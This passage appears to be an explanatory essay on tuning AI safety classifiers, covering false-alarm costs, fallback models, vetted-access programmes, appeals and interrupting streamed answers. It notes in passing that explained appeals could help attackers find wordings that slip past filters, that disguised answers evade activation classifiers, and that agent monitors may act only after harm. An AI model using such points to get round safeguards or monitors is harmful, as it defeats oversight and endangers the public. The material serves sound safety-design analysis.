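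Claude Fable 5 is an extreme real example. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch because it judged that the model could seriously help someone developing a biological weapon. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

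Anthropic says this filter has a single boundary and, as a safety margin, blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. A grey zone would send those requests to a second check instead. This would work only if a stronger classifier could separate them from dangerous requests, and Anthropic says the two are often hard to tell apart in biology.

A user whose request is blocked on Fable 5 usually still gets an answer. When the classifier flags a biology request, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. A false alarm therefore does less harm, so the operator can reasonably accept more of them. The publisher's calculation counted a refused reader as one unit of harm. If a fallback answer cut that to a tenth, blocking everything in the grey zone would make sense when a miss is more than about 65 times as bad as a full refusal, instead of 646 times.

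Even with the fallback, the safeguards can disrupt a user's task. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the model's successor, reports benchmark results with the safeguards on. In a computer-use test, both models scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened. Fable 5 also scored zero on such tasks in a business-workflow test. An interruption during a long task may therefore be worse for a user than a single refused question.

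In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework should now mostly get through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

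The company says that the new classifier still generally detects harmful content, but it gives no miss rate. The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to block less, so without miss rates from before and after the change, an outsider can't tell how much of the 85% reduction comes from better classification and how much from a higher threshold.

The cybersecurity figures also mix two changes. Anthropic says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that lets the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic still redirects requests to write exploits, test a network by attacking it or scan compiled programs for weaknesses. Because some requests that were once correctly blocked are now allowed, interventions can fall without any improvement in the classifier.

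Complaints are weaker evidence of who is affected. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist objected that Fable 5's original safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Neither source gives a false-alarm rate, but the founder's account suggests that false alarms can push developers toward another model, which the first company's filter doesn't cover.

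### Access for vetted users

A biologist and a would-be attacker can send the same request. Even a better classifier can't tell them apart from the text alone, but information about the user can separate them. Suppose a request to the publisher's assistant from an unknown reader has a 10% chance of being an attempt to get a spoiler for a bad reason. With the costs used earlier, the upper edge of the grey zone is 8.8%, so the filter blocks the request. If the odds are a hundredth as high for a verified editor, the probability falls to about 0.11%, and the same request goes to the second check.

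Trusted access programmes work on a similar principle, although they usually change the rules instead of calculating probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. Approved users get more detailed answers on subjects with both harmful and beneficial uses, but the filter still blocks help with weapons.

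Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that involved writing exploits to show that a vulnerability is real. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's setting for verified security professionals, it completed 92%. On authorised attack simulations, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The model is the same in both settings, so nearly all of the difference must come from safeguards that block this work for ordinary users. OpenAI reports that even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests outside the programme's intended scope.

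Vetting helps only people who can pass it. OpenAI's life-science programme is for select institutions that have a service agreement with the company, which excludes most students and independent researchers. In cybersecurity, individuals can also verify their identity and apply. So far, Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, only to a set of American organisations, but it plans to expand access.

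A trusted account is also more valuable to steal. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for, requires extra account security for Daybreak Blue and continues to monitor approved users. It also makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

Appeals could help users who don't qualify for a programme. Each successful appeal would also give the operator a labelled false alarm to use in retraining the second check. But users have no reason to report a miss, so an operator who tuned the filter mainly on complaints would gradually make it more permissive. Attackers could appeal too, and an appeal process that explained each decision would help them find a wording that gets past the filter.

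### Waiting or stopping midway

A second check takes time, and the operator has to decide what the user sees in the meantime. Withholding the answer until the check is finished is safest, but the operator can also show the answer as the model writes it and stop if the check finds harm. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the company may withhold output from flagged users until the monitor has cleared it, and in other cases it may run the monitor during generation and interrupt.

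In Xin and colleagues' tests, o3 took roughly seven seconds per sample. A second check that slow would make a chatbot tiresome to use if it delayed every answer. If it delayed only 5.5% of exchanges, the average delay would be about 0.4 seconds, but one exchange in 18 would still take seven seconds longer. At Anthropic's ratio, 109 of every 110 people who waited would then get their answer. A fast classifier is therefore a better second check for live chat than a slow reasoning model of similar accuracy.

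Stopping a response midway avoids the wait but lets some text through. If a model writes 50 tokens per second and the check takes two seconds, the user can read about 75 words before the filter blocks the rest. Those first words may be of little use in a set of laboratory instructions, but in the publisher's case they could easily include the murderer's name.

For some higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's activations as it writes. If they detect signs of harm, the system pauses the text while a separate check examines it, and the answer continues if the content is harmless. Most users never notice a delay, and little harmful text should appear before the pause if the classifiers detect the harm early. A disguised answer that doesn't trigger the classifiers isn't paused.

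Interrupting a model is riskier when it can use tools, because stopping an answer doesn't undo an action. OpenAI says this about a different monitor, which runs while Astra works and looks for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, but harmful actions may happen first. To prevent them with a second check, an operator would have to make the model wait before each risky step, even though most of those steps would be harmless.
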